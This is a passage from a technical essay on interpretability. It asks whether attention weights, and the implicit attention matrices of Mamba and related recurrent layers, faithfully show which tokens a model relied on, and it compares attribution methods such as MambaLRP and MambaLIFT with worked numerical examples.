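Serrano and Smith (2019) gave attention an easier test in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They asked only whether a weight shows how much an input to the attention layer mattered, ignoring the layers below. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and reran the final layer. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating. Most used recurrent or convolutional encoders, and again none was a transformer.

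The main model's last attention layer weights the sentences of a document. Removing the sentence with the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, which is some evidence that attention weights reflect importance. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since several sentences in a question about sport may each reveal the topic.

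They then removed inputs one after another until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention weight needed fewer than a random order, but often more than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half the test documents. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the weight often did slightly better still.

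This gradient depends on the vector that the weight multiplies, and it measures how much adding more of that vector would push the output toward the chosen class. The product of weight and gradient is therefore close to a token contribution, measured in the direction of the decision. So the rankings that accounted for the values did better than the one that used weights alone.

### The size of what the weight multiplies

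*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) makes a similar point about transformers. An attention layer transforms each token's vector x into f(x), multiplies it by the attention weight α, and adds up the results. The paper proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector, ‖αf(x)‖, and calls this norm-based analysis. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and a transformed vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a transformed vector of length 2. Their contributions have lengths of 0.09 and 0.2, so the token with the smaller weight contributes more than twice as much.

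A vector's length alone can still mislead, because two long vectors may point in opposite directions and cancel, and a long vector may have no effect on the answer. But length is clearly better than the attention weight. Pitorro and Treviso's contribution scores for Mamba, which did better than the weights in their copying test, also use a vector's length.

Attention sinks show that a token can get a large weight and still have little effect on the output. In a transformer, softmax forces each row of weights to sum to one, so a head must distribute that weight even when none of the earlier tokens is useful. If the first token's transformed vector is very short, the head can put most of its weight there and add almost nothing to the output. A heat map of the weights would then make the first token look dominant in that layer, even though it contributes very little.

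In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) directly compared attention with causal importance in transformers. They optimised a single artificial input vector until a language model could reproduce a whole passage from it. The vector became a sink, drawing 20% to 60% of the attention in some layers. Placing it in front of the original text also damaged the model's other abilities. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 61.9% to 40.8%.

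They blocked attention to the vector in selected layers (attention knockout) to find where it caused the damage. Blocking it in the first several layers brought accuracy back to normal. The vector drew the most attention in late layers, yet blocking it in any one of those made almost no difference. When they started from the last layer and worked backwards, accuracy recovered only once the blocking reached the early layers. Two smaller models, Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B, gave consistent results.

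In these models, the amount of attention was a poor guide to where the vector had its effect. The vector mattered a great deal, but in layers that would not have stood out on a heat map. An ordinary first token might behave differently, because Tarasov and colleagues had optimised theirs for an unusual job.

### A sink without softmax

Mamba has no softmax, so it does not have to put spare weight on any token. The first-token sink that *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* reports in Falcon-Mamba-7B must therefore have a cause other than softmax.

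The test used 170 inputs of 16 tokens each and sampled 200 of the 4,096 channels in every layer. For each channel, the researchers averaged the first column of the implicit attention matrix, which contains the first token's weight in every output. They counted a channel as having a sink when this average exceeded 0.3. The share of channels with a sink rose with depth, and the first position scored higher than any other.

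The paper's explanation is that successive layers pull the later tokens' vectors toward the first token's direction. The proof covers an idealised model in which depth is continuous and, among other conditions, all channels share one step size and one decay rate. In that model, from almost any starting point, the tokens converge on the first token's direction or its exact opposite. Real Mamba layers have separate step sizes for different channels, so the theorem suggests a mechanism for Falcon-Mamba but does not prove that it operates there.

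The threshold of 0.3 is also hard to interpret. In a transformer it would mean 30% of the available attention, but in Mamba the other weights in the row could be 0.01 or 3. Moving the step size from the weight to the value would change the count without changing the computation. Because the measure keeps each weight's sign, a channel that strongly subtracts the first token counts as having no sink. Comparing positions helps with the problem of scale, because a general growth of weights with depth would tend to raise every position's score.

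The inputs were short, so the first token had little time to fade. More importantly, the test measured only the weights. The researchers did not multiply them by the first token's values or remove the token to see what changed. They have good evidence that Falcon-Mamba's weights concentrate on the first token, but how much that token contributes is still unknown. If their explanation is right, the token's position may matter less than the weights suggest, because the later tokens' vectors would already point in the same direction.

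### What counts as faithful

Part of the 2019 dispute was about what "explanation" means. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it represents the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may trust it for reasons unrelated to the model.

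Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, but they identified three assumptions behind the tests researchers use. The first is that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained alternatives rely on this. The second is that a model reasons similarly on similar inputs when it gives similar outputs, which Jacovi and Goldberg see behind Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Heat maps and deletion tests, such as Serrano and Smith's, depend on this assumption.

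Jacovi and Goldberg don't endorse all of these. They argue that any explanation simpler than the model must lose information, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. It is more useful to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. They also want to keep human judgement out of the measurement, because people can only say what the model should have used.

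Usefulness doesn't show that an explanation is accurate either. They imagine a heat map that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. This map would help people make better decisions by alerting them to errors, but it would misrepresent how the model made every prediction. Similarly, hints from Mamba's maps raised accuracy on a sarcasm test in the AMPLIFY experiments. This shows that the hints can help a model, but not that they record what Mamba used.

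### Which objections carry over

The problem of mixed positions applies to Mamba almost unchanged. In any layer after the first, the input at position 5 can contain information from all of the first five tokens, much as a BiLSTM's hidden state can contain information from the whole text. Replacing weights with contributions doesn't solve this, because a contribution also belongs to a position in a layer rather than to an original token.

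Jain and Wallace's gradient test would have to be adapted for Mamba. Within one channel of one Mamba layer, if the coefficients are frozen, the gradient of output i with respect to input j is exactly the weight α_ij, so we would learn nothing from comparing them. A useful version would have to compare the weights with the effect of the original words on the final prediction. We would also have to choose how to treat negative weights and how to combine thousands of channels, and each choice could change the correlation.

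The gap between weights and contributions is a bigger problem for Mamba than for the attention models studied in 2019, whose weights were positive and summed to one. In Mamba, a weight can be negative or arbitrarily large, and counting the step size as part of the value instead of the weight changes the map of weights without changing the computation. Raw weights therefore fail any test of faithfulness that requires identical computations to have identical explanations. Contributions pass this test because regrouping the factors doesn't change them.

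Removing a term is simpler in Mamba. Serrano and Smith had to rescale the remaining weights to keep the result within the range the model was trained on. The rows of Mamba's implicit attention matrix have no fixed sum, so a researcher can subtract one token's term and leave the others unchanged. The result may still be unlike any input the later layers received in training.

The uniform-weight test has a rough equivalent too. In Gu and Dao's copying experiment, the selective layer did far better than the one with constant coefficients, so the model needs weights that depend on the input, at least on that task.

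### Can Mamba's weights be swapped?

The argument from alternative weights is the hardest to apply to Mamba. Jain and Wallace could shuffle a text's weights because each text had one row of them, and any positive numbers that summed to one were a possible row. In Mamba, the entries of the implicit attention matrix constrain one another, so they can't be shuffled freely.

In the three-token example, tokens 1 and 2 have weights 2.7 and −1.2 in the second output, and 0.9 and −0.4 in the third. The ratio is −2.25 in both outputs because, once the layer has processed token 2, its state holds the two tokens in a fixed proportion, and every later step scales both by the same factor. This recurrence could not produce a matrix with 0.9 and −0.4 swapped in the third row and the second row unchanged.

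The state in that example is a single number. With N numbers, each can fade at its own rate and each output can mix them differently, so the ratio can vary from row to row. But for all outputs after a given point, the weights on the tokens before that point are still mixtures of the same N patterns. When a text is much longer than N, randomly shuffling each row will almost certainly break this rule.

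A researcher also cannot change just one entry by adjusting the selection parameters. In the example, raising Δ_2 from 0.1 to 2.3 changes four of the six weights, because the step size affects both how strongly the layer writes token 2 and how much of token 1 it keeps. As Ali and colleagues point out, only A and the step size differ between channels, so changing B_j or C_i for one channel changes it for every channel in the layer.

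Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that attention weights are not a free-standing part of the model applies even more strongly to Mamba, because Jain and Wallace's shuffled weights were at least valid attention weights, while a shuffled Mamba matrix may not correspond to any recurrence of the same size. There is one partial exception when only the last output matters, as it may in the top layer of a classifier. A suitable choice of B_j can then produce any single row in one channel, but the other rows and channels would also change.

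A fair version of the test would train a second Mamba to match the first one's predictions with different matrices. This might well succeed, since many sets of three weights turn the inputs 2, 5 and 1 into an output of 1.2, and Mamba's weights don't have to be positive or sum to one. Success would count against the claim that the model gave its answer *because* it weighted the tokens in one particular way. It would not refute the narrower claim about contributions, since the layer did use 0.9, −0.4 and 1.4 on this input.

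### An inherited problem or a starting point

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) apply the older criticism directly to Mamba in *MambaLRP*, which introduces the rival method of that name. They grant that implicit attention can offer some insight, but say that methods built on it "inherit the limitations of using attention as an explanation". The two limitations they name are that the scores may not line up with the tokens they seem to describe, and that the methods do poorly in faithfulness tests.

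The concern about alignment is justified for Mamba for the same reason as for the BiLSTM. Whether the claim about test results holds depends on the method and the matrix. The 2019 experiments can't settle this because they involved neither Mamba nor contributions.

Wolf and colleagues accept that attention is "not inherently explainable", but reply that many successful methods for explaining transformers build on attention matrices, and that implicit matrices make the same methods available for Mamba. On this view, researchers should judge the finished method by its results.

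That is a reasonable answer, although it gives up the claim that anyone can read an explanation directly from the heat map. It may also concede too much, because in their image tests, raw weights from the whole-block matrix already produced most of the gap that the gradient-based maps achieved, and about twice the gap of raw weights from the recurrence alone. The quality of a raw map appears to depend substantially on how much of the block the matrix covers, so a general verdict on "attention" is too coarse for these models.

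Like the maps it criticises, MambaLRP fails to account for a token's effect on how strongly the layer weights other tokens, because it treats the selection parameters as constants when it passes relevance back through the recurrence.

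## Whether the matrix can show counterfactual dependence when its entries depend on the input

A token affects later outputs by two routes. Its value enters the weighted sum (the content path), and it also sets some of the coefficients that weight this value and others (the selection path). The implicit attention matrix describes the content path exactly. For a single channel, we can find what the matrix omits by working out how an output changes when one input changes and the coefficients are allowed to change with it.

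### What the derivative contains

Take a state of one number, and write a_k for the decay at token k, b_k for how strongly the layer writes the token, and c_k for how it reads the state there. All three are functions of the token's value x_k. For outputs after position k, the token matters only through the state at step k:

h_k = a_k h_(k−1) + b_k x_k

From then on, the layer multiplies the state by later decays and finally by c_i, and none of these depend on token k. The product rule therefore gives, for every later output i,

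∂y_i/∂x_k = c_i (a_i … a_(k+1)) [b_k + b′_k x_k + a′_k h_(k−1)]

where a prime marks the derivative with respect to x_k. Only the part with b_k is the matrix entry α_ik. The part with b′_k x_k arises because a change in the token changes how strongly the layer writes it. The part with a′_k h_(k−1) arises because it also changes how much the layer keeps of everything before it.

In the three-token example, where Δ_2 rises by 0.02 for each unit of x_2, the sensitivity of y_3 to x_2 is about −0.8. The matrix entry contributes −0.40, stronger writing of token 2 contributes another −0.40, and faster forgetting of token 1 contributes −0.04.

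The expression in square brackets does not depend on i. When the state is a single number, the true sensitivities in a column below the diagonal therefore equal the matrix entries multiplied by one factor, about 2.1 in the example. The column correctly shows how a token's influence rises and falls over later outputs, but its overall size and sign can be wrong. When the state has N numbers, each has its own factor, so the pattern of rises and falls can be wrong too.

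Horbatko (2026), in *Sessa*, draws the same distinction while comparing Mamba's memory with that of a new architecture. One derivative holds the coefficients fixed, and for Mamba it equals the matrix entry. The other, which Horbatko calls end-to-end, lets them change. The paper proves that Mamba's end-to-end derivative is at most a constant times a factor that shrinks as the step sizes after the token add up. Part of the constant, the sensitivity of the decay times a limit on the size of the state, corresponds to a′_k h_(k−1). So if later tokens erase the state, they erase a token's influence by both paths. The bound doesn't determine how much the two derivatives differ before that happens.

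In a real Mamba layer, the gap is larger than the formula gives, because a_k and b_k also depend on the token's other channels, and this channel's matrix has no entry for that dependence.

### A token that only erases

Suppose A = −1, C_3 = 1, and token 1 writes 1 to an empty state. Token 2 has the value 0 in this channel but a step size of 2.303, so its decay is 0.1. Token 3 has a decay of 0.9. Leaving aside token 3's own term, which stays the same throughout, the contributions to y_3 are:

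- token 1: 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09
- token 2: 0

Replacing token 2 with a filler word that also has the value 0 here but has a decay of 0.9 changes token 1's contribution to 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. The second position contributes 0 in both cases, so a contribution map would leave it blank, even though changing the token there raised the output by 0.72.

The raw weight α_32 doesn't show the effect either. If B_2 is 1, the weight is 0.9 × 2.303 = 2.07, but this only measures what a unit of content at position 2 would add to the output with the coefficients fixed. If B_2 is 0, the weight is 0, but the output still rises by 0.72.

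The erasure appears in the matrix as a low weight for token 1, only 0.09. But that weight would also be low if the layer had written token 1 weakly or if token 3 had done the erasing. A researcher who looked up the decays could trace the low weight to token 2, but would still need the filler's step size to predict the effect of the replacement. A second matrix, computed for the edited text, would show the change, since α_31 would be 0.81. Implicit attention can therefore help explain a counterfactual that someone has already run, but a researcher can't predict its result from one matrix alone.

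### Direct and indirect effects

Causal inference calls the effects along these two paths direct and indirect. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) considers a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may also affect their recovery. To find the drug's natural direct effect, we imagine giving a patient the drug and the same amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. To find its indirect effect, we imagine withholding the drug but giving the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

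Mamba's selection parameters are mediators, like the aspirin. A token's contribution is how much the output would fall if the token's value became zero while the coefficients stayed as the original token had set them. Apart from the sign, this is a natural direct effect. Zero is a convenient reference, but there may be no real token with that value in the channel. When the filler replaces the erasing token, the direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect, through the parameters, is 0.72.

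Here the two effects add up to the total, but Pearl shows that in nonlinear models they generally don't. Take the replacement from the earlier three-token example, in which token 2's value falls from 5 to 0 and its step size rises from 0.1 to 2.3:

| What changes at position 2 | y_3 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | |
| Value only (direct effect) | 3.2 | +2.0 |
| Step size only (indirect effect) | about −44 | about −45 |
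| Both (total effect) | 1.6 | +0.4 |

The indirect effect is very large because the layer now writes the old value of 5 with a strength of −9.2. By Pearl's theorem, the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Restoring only the old step size after the replacement raises y_3 from 1.6 to 3.2, so the reverse indirect effect is 1.6 and the total effect is 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4. How much of a token's effect comes from selection therefore depends on which value is in place when the step size changes.

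Pearl generalises the idea to path-specific effects, in which a change travels along chosen paths while every other path receives the old value. In Mamba, this would let a researcher separate a token's effect on the decay from its effect on how strongly the layer writes that token's value. Such effects are hard to estimate in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Researchers can measure them directly in a neural network by running it twice on the same text and replacing an internal value in the second run, though they still have to choose the path and the replacement.

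### How transformers differ

A transformer's attention weights also depend on the tokens, so holding the weights fixed omits part of a token's effect there too. Changing an earlier token changes its key, so later positions attend to it more or less, and softmax rescales the other weights in their rows. Changing the token at the current position changes the query and therefore the whole row, much as changing C_i does in Mamba.

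Under softmax attention, an earlier token k with almost no weight in the matrix has almost no local influence through its key. If its weight is p_ik, its value vector is v_k, and the head's output is y_i, then a small change in the score between positions i and k changes the output at the rate p_ik (v_k − y_i), which is proportional to the weight. In a related result, Horbatko proves that the total change in a row of weights is at most twice the token's weight times the sensitivity of its score.

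Mamba has no equivalent bound, because a′_k h_(k−1) can be large even when b_k is zero. A token in Mamba can suppress everything before it while its own entry stays at zero, whereas a token in softmax attention can reduce the weights of others only by gaining weight itself, which is visible in the matrix. However, the softmax bound covers only small changes. If a replacement token has a very different key, it could take most of the weight in the row even though the original had hardly any.

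Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, measured how well frozen attention tracks full sensitivity in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a transformer. They totalled the attention each token received across all heads and positions, weighting it by the length of the vector each head would write from that token. They then estimated how strongly the model's outputs respond to a small change in the token's embedding, with nothing frozen. After removing the effect of position, the average rank correlation over 85 documents was 0.64. It was 0.53 with unweighted attention, and close to zero when the two measurements came from different documents. Frozen attention is therefore a useful but incomplete guide to which tokens this model is sensitive to.

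Maiorca and colleagues measured the same sensitivity in four Mamba models. It correlated at 0.42 to 0.47 with the average attention profile of a large group of transformers, compared with 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same documents. This suggests that Mamba depends on roughly the same tokens as a transformer. But they didn't compare Mamba's sensitivity with its own implicit attention, so we can't tell from this result how well Mamba's matrices track what it is sensitive to.

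### MambaLRP treats the coefficients as constants

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues respond to the selection terms by removing them. They start from relevance conservation, which requires the inputs' scores to add up to the output being explained. Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input by the output's derivative with respect to that input, meets this requirement in a linear layer. Their Proposition 4.2 shows that the method fails to meet it in Mamba's recurrence, and that the discrepancy comes entirely from derivatives that pass through the selection parameters.

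The failure appears in the three-token example, where multiplying token 2's value of 5 by its sensitivity gives about −4.2, although the token contributed only −2.0. If the coefficients of the other two tokens are constant, the three scores add up to about −1, while the output is 1.2.

This is why MambaLRP holds Ā, B̄ and C constant, which restores conservation. At every step, it divides the state's relevance between the current input and the previous state, in proportion to what each put in. Working backward from the output of 1.2:

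1. The final state of 0.6 consists of 0.7 from token 3 and −0.1 from the previous state. Token 3 receives 1.4, and the previous state receives −0.2.
2. That previous state of −0.2 consists of 1.8 left over from token 1 and −2.0 written by token 2. Token 1 receives 1.8, and token 2 receives −2.0.

Inside the recurrence, MambaLRP's scores are the token contributions, the same scores you get by multiplying the implicit attention weights by their inputs. The two methods treat the rest of the network differently, but both give the erasing token a score of zero.

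Freezing the coefficients nevertheless greatly improved the explanations. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran a perturbation test like the earlier ones on images, using the gap between the two orders of removal as the score. Without the rule for the recurrence, MambaLRP's score fell from 1.98 to 0.58 for a small language model on film reviews, and from 4.72 to 0.14 for Vision Mamba on ImageNet. Removing either of their other two rules for Mamba lowered the score by at most 0.7.

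Scores that ignored selection did much better than a gradient that included it. This is a little surprising, because the test reruns the whole model after each replacement, so changes in selection affect the outcome. The likely reason is that a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas replacing a word or blanking a patch is a large change. The result is good evidence for freezing the coefficients over using a local gradient, but there are other ways to include selection.

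### MambaLIFT divides the credit

Kakati and Puhan keep the selection terms in MambaLIFT. The method compares VMamba's score for a class on the actual image with its score on a reference image, such as random noise. It divides the difference among parts of the image, and between content and selection.

The difficulty is that the recurrence multiplies quantities that both change. Suppose a decay a multiplies a state h. Moving from the reference to the actual image changes the product by

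h⁰ Δa + a⁰ Δh + Δa Δh

where ⁰ marks a reference value and Δ here means "change in", not the step size. The last term exists only because both factors changed, so neither has a better claim to it. MambaLIFT gives half to each. When the layer writes an input, it multiplies three factors: the step size, B and the input's value. There, MambaLIFT splits each two-way interaction in half and the three-way interaction into thirds. This matches the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over every order in which the factors could change. It does so only for this one product, not for the network as a whole.

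The erasing example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Let the reference be a sequence in which token 1 writes nothing and token 2 has a decay of 0.9. Without token 3's unchanged term, the output is 0 in the reference and 0.09 in the actual sequence. Three rules divide that 0.09 as follows:

| Decay used to carry token 1's credit | Token 1 | Token 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual value, 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
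| Reference value, 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.72 | 0.09 |
| Midpoint, 0.5 (MambaLIFT) | 0.45 | −0.36 | 0.09 |

Freezing the coefficients gives the top row. All three rules conserve the total, but they differ in whether they attribute any effect to token 2. Kakati and Puhan tested the same three options on 1,000 images with the smaller of their two VMamba models. The midpoint map had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the map that used actual decays and 0.54 with the one that used reference decays.

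They also varied the rule for the three-factor product:

| How the interactions are divided | Share of the score difference recovered | Rank correlation with MambaLIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Equally (MambaLIFT) | 100% | 1 |
| Equally, but pairing two factors first | 100% | 0.995 to 0.997 |
| To the later factor, in the order step size, B, value | 100% | 0.83 |
| To the later factor, in the order value, B, step size | 100% | 0.85 |
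| Left out (first-order terms only) | −0.7% | 0.15 |

The figure of −0.7% means that interactions are far too large to treat as a small correction, so an explanation relative to a reference has to assign them somehow. It doesn't mean that interactions produce the entire prediction, because positive and negative terms can cancel in the total, and the effect of leaving out the interactions compounds over the model's 14 blocks.

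Conservation doesn't determine how to split credit among the factors, since six of the seven rules tested in that experiment satisfy it and some of those six give noticeably different maps. An equal split is reasonable because it treats the factors alike, but that justification rests on fairness rather than on how VMamba works. Kakati and Puhan agree that conservation is an accounting property and doesn't make an explanation unique or causally valid.

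### The choice of reference

The choice of reference image affects the map even more than the choice of rule. In a separate test, Kakati and Puhan compared the map for a reference image of one average colour with the maps for other references. A black image left almost the same score difference to explain (8.93 against 8.94), but the two maps had a rank correlation of only 0.11. The correlation was 0.22 for a white image and between 0.11 and 0.30 for blurred versions of the original. Averaging over four noise images raised it to 0.39.

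This is what we should expect, since any effect is relative to an alternative. It also suggests a way to avoid the ambiguity. If the reference differs from the actual input at only one token, no other token can receive credit, so a conserving method has to give that token the whole change. In the erasing example, a reference that keeps token 1 and replaces only token 2 gives token 2 a score of −0.72 under all three rules, which is exactly its effect compared with the filler. But this requires a separate comparison for every token, and each comparison gives the same total as running the model twice.

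MambaLIFT's broader findings about selection are therefore tentative. With noise references, content had positive relevance in all 14 blocks, while selection had negative relevance in nine. The ranking of blocks by relevance was more stable across references for content, with correlations of at least 0.88, than for selection, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.80.

Crediting selection also improved faithfulness only modestly. When the test replaced pixels with the average colour, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 and MambaLRP 3.88 on the smaller model, and 3.81 and 3.72 on the larger one. When the test used blurred pixels instead, the two methods scored nearly the same. The methods differ in other ways, so the gain may not come from selection. MambaLIFT's scores for individual mechanisms also poorly predicted the effects of resetting those mechanisms. The VMamba models have a one-number state and no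 output gate, so a Mamba language model might behave differently.

### Delta-rule layers

Some newer recurrent layers read from memory before writing to it. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) describes DeltaNet, whose state is a matrix that stores values under keys. For each token, the layer looks up the value stored under the token's key, v_old, and writes only the correction, β(v − v_old), where v is the token's new value and β sets the strength of the update. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the use of its successor, Gated DeltaNet, in the language model Qwen3.5, where only a quarter of the layers use full attention.

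The DeltaNet output is still a weighted sum, but we can write it in two ways. The paper treats the corrections as "pseudo" values and weights each by how well its key matches the current query. We can also unroll the recurrence in terms of the original values. Each update multiplies the old state by (I − β k kᵀ), which removes part of what the layer had stored under key k, so the weight of v_i in output t is

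β_i k_iᵀ (I − β_(i+1) k_(i+1) k_(i+1)ᵀ) … (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) q_t

where q_t is the query at position t. Suppose token 1 stores 5 under some key, and token 2 has the same key, a value of 3 and β = 1. The layer writes a correction of −2, so the memory now holds 3. A third token that looks up this key without changing the memory gets 3.

| Terms of the sum | Token 1 | Token 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
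| Corrections | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| Original values | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Both sums are exact, but each correctly predicts a different counterfactual. If token 1 had stored 7 instead of 5, the output would still be 3, as its contribution of 0 in the second row suggests. If an unrelated token with a perpendicular key replaced token 2, the output would be 5, which matches removing the −2 from the first row. Removing the 3 from the second row would wrongly predict an output of 0. The two rows differ here because a correction depends on everything stored before it, so it already includes the erasure, which a sum over original values does not attribute to any token.

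Gated DeltaNet also shrinks the whole memory at each step, before it computes the correction. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that this decay affects everything in the state, while the correction is specific to a key. A token can lower all earlier weights together, as in Mamba-2, or change what the layer stored under a similar key. The selection path therefore depends on how similar the tokens' keys are as well as on their gates.

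*DeltaTrace* (2026) extends reference-based attribution to these layers. It passes credit from the memory back to the previous memory, the value, the key, and the gates that control forgetting and writing. How the credit is split again depends on which run supplies the fixed quantities, so the method computes the split once from the original activations and once from the reference activations, then averages the two. In the erasing example, averaging the two one-sided rules gives MambaLIFT's midpoint result.

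### LSTMs

The LSTM also has an implicit weighted sum. Levy, Lee and colleagues unrolled its memory cell in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* (2018), six years before Ali and colleagues unrolled Mamba. A token's weight is its input gate multiplied by every later forget gate. Each number in the cell has its own weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and can only shrink over time.

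The counterfactual problem is worse in an LSTM because its gates also depend on the previous output. In a single Mamba layer, changing token k alters a_k, b_k and c_k but not the coefficients of later tokens. In an LSTM, the change alters the output at step k, which alters the gates at step k + 1 and, through them, later outputs and gates. The derivative therefore has selection terms at every later step. In an LSTM version of the erasing example, token 1 could even influence how much of its own content is erased at token 2. The content that an LSTM writes also depends on the previous output, so a term in the sum can't be cleanly attributed to one token.

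Levy and colleagues trained simpler versions of the LSTM to test how much it needs these dependencies. In one version, both the gates and the content depended only on the current token, much as in Mamba.

| Model | Language modelling, medium (perplexity, lower is better) | Language modelling, large (perplexity, lower is better) | Translation (BLEU, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 83.9 | 78.8 | 38.2 |
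| Gates and content see only the current token | 83.3 | 82.9 | 37.0 |
| No gates | 140.9 | 126.1 | 26.5 |

The simpler version did nearly as well as the full LSTM and far better than a network without gates, so a weighted sum whose coefficients come from the tokens alone is enough for most of the LSTM's performance. But an LSTM trained with the extra paths may still rely on them, so we can't ignore them when explaining it.

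Stacking layers restores a similar dependence in Mamba models. The second layer's inputs already mix information from several tokens, so changing the first token can alter how strongly that layer writes, keeps and reads every later token.

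## Gates, activations and convolutions outside the matrix

The implicit attention matrix α covers only the recurrence, not the convolution, the SiLU activation or the gate. A map of α can therefore represent the recurrence exactly and still misrepresent how the block used the tokens.

### The gate changes how channels add up

In each channel, the gate multiplies the recurrence's output at position i by a single number computed from the current token. This scales every weight in row i of that channel's matrix by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. For one output of one channel, leaving out the gate therefore does little harm unless the gate is negative, which reverses the sign of the whole row. The gate can be negative because SiLU can fall as low as −0.28.

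The problem comes when we combine channels, because each has its own gate. In the three-token example, the tokens contributed 1.8, −2.0 and 1.4 to the third output. Suppose that a second channel has contributions of 0.2, 3.0 and 0.4, and that the output projection simply adds the two channels:

| Gates on the two channels | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
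| 0.1 and 1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.5 |

Token 2's total goes from the smallest to the largest, although neither channel's matrix has changed. A published map that averages α over channels gives every channel the same weight, as in the first row.

In a trained model, some channels can affect the output far more than others. Trędowicz and colleagues calculated how strongly each channel of VideoMamba affects the class score, given its gate and the output projection, and found that a few channels account for most of the effect. This is why READ can keep only 96 of the 768 channels in a block and lose little. An equal average over all 768 would mostly reflect channels that hardly affect the class score.

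### The convolution moves information before the scan

Mamba's convolution replaces each value with a weighted sum of itself and, by default, the three values before it. The weights differ between channels but are the same for every input. A large entry in column j of α may therefore be due to token j or any of the three tokens before it.

In the small VideoMamba model, the first block's convolution puts 63% of its weight on the current patch. Averaged over all 24 blocks, the current patch gets only 32%, the patch before it in the scan gets 34%, and the two before that get the rest. A typical column therefore reflects the three preceding patches more than the patch itself.

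In language-like tasks, the convolution can handle some of the information flow that we would expect to find in the attention map. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models on associative recall. The model reads pairs of keys and values, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", then sees one key again and has to produce its value. After a second "C", the right answer is 3. The best version of Mamba assigned the right answer a probability of 90%. Mamba failed to learn the task without the convolution, or with one that covered only the current token. A convolution of width two was enough to make learning possible.

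To find where the model joined each key to its value, they replaced the key with a wrong one, which made the model lose the correct answer. They then restored the original output of a convolution at one position at a time. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task, restoring the first layer's convolution output at the *next* key recovered the answer. In the example, this means the model stores the pair "C 3" at the position of F.

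An α map for the final C should therefore highlight F, which has nothing to do with the answer. The map would correctly show that the recurrence reads from that position, but it would mislead anyone who took the column label literally. Arora and colleagues did not compute such maps, and their models were small and trained on artificial data. In a second task, where related symbols could be further apart, Mamba reached 93% even without a convolution, so it doesn't always need one to link tokens.

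The convolution is also sensitive to order. *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) describes a synthetic task that treats two orders of the same pair of symbols, "34" and "43", symmetrically. A standard Mamba learned the function for "34" perfectly but did not extend it to "43". When the researchers set all the convolution's weights to 1, the model favoured the symmetric solution. This effect arises in the convolution, before the recurrence, so α alone could not explain it.

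One remedy is to reassign credit to the tokens that the convolution mixed. READ spreads each position's score over four patches in the same frame, in proportion to the size of the convolution's weights. This improved faithfulness over shifting the map by one patch on all three video datasets, with a significance of at least 6.3σ over 2,000 clips. Blurring the weights made the results worse, so the benefit does not come from smoothing alone.

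Two other checks suggest that the correction only roughly describes the convolution. Shuffling the sets of weights among channels worked just as well on Something-Something V2. Keeping the weights' signs, as the real convolution does, lowered the faithfulness score to −0.087, below that of a random map. This is probably because a patch's true share depends on its value as well as on the convolution's weight. A negative weight on a negative value makes a positive contribution, but READ's correction doesn't use the values.

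### A matrix for the whole block

Wolf and colleagues instead build the missing steps into the matrix. For one channel, let p be the list of values that enter the convolution, one per token. The derivation follows the block in order:

1. The convolution is a fixed weighted sum, so we can write it as Mp. Each row of the matrix M holds the convolution's weights, shifted one place along from the row above.
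2. SiLU multiplies each number by its sigmoid, a value between 0 and 1. If we put these sigmoids on the diagonal of a matrix Z, the activation's output is ZMp.
3. The recurrence multiplies that by α, giving αZMp.
4. The gate multiplies each position by its own number. With the gate values on the diagonal of W′, the result is W′αZMp.

The whole-block matrix is therefore

H = W′ α Z M

and its entry for token j in output i is

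H_ij = g_i Σ_k α_ik σ_k m_(k−j)

where g_i is the gate, σ_k is the sigmoid at position k, and m_(k−j) is the convolution's weight on a token k − j places back. The sum runs over the positions into which the convolution carried token j.

The effect can be large. In the three-token example, the recurrence received the values 2, 5 and 1. Suppose that they came from a convolution that gives a weight of 0.5 to the current token and 0.5 to the one before, followed by SiLU. The values before the convolution must then have been about 4.4, 5.6 and −3.1. With the gate set to 1, the third row changes as follows:

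| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
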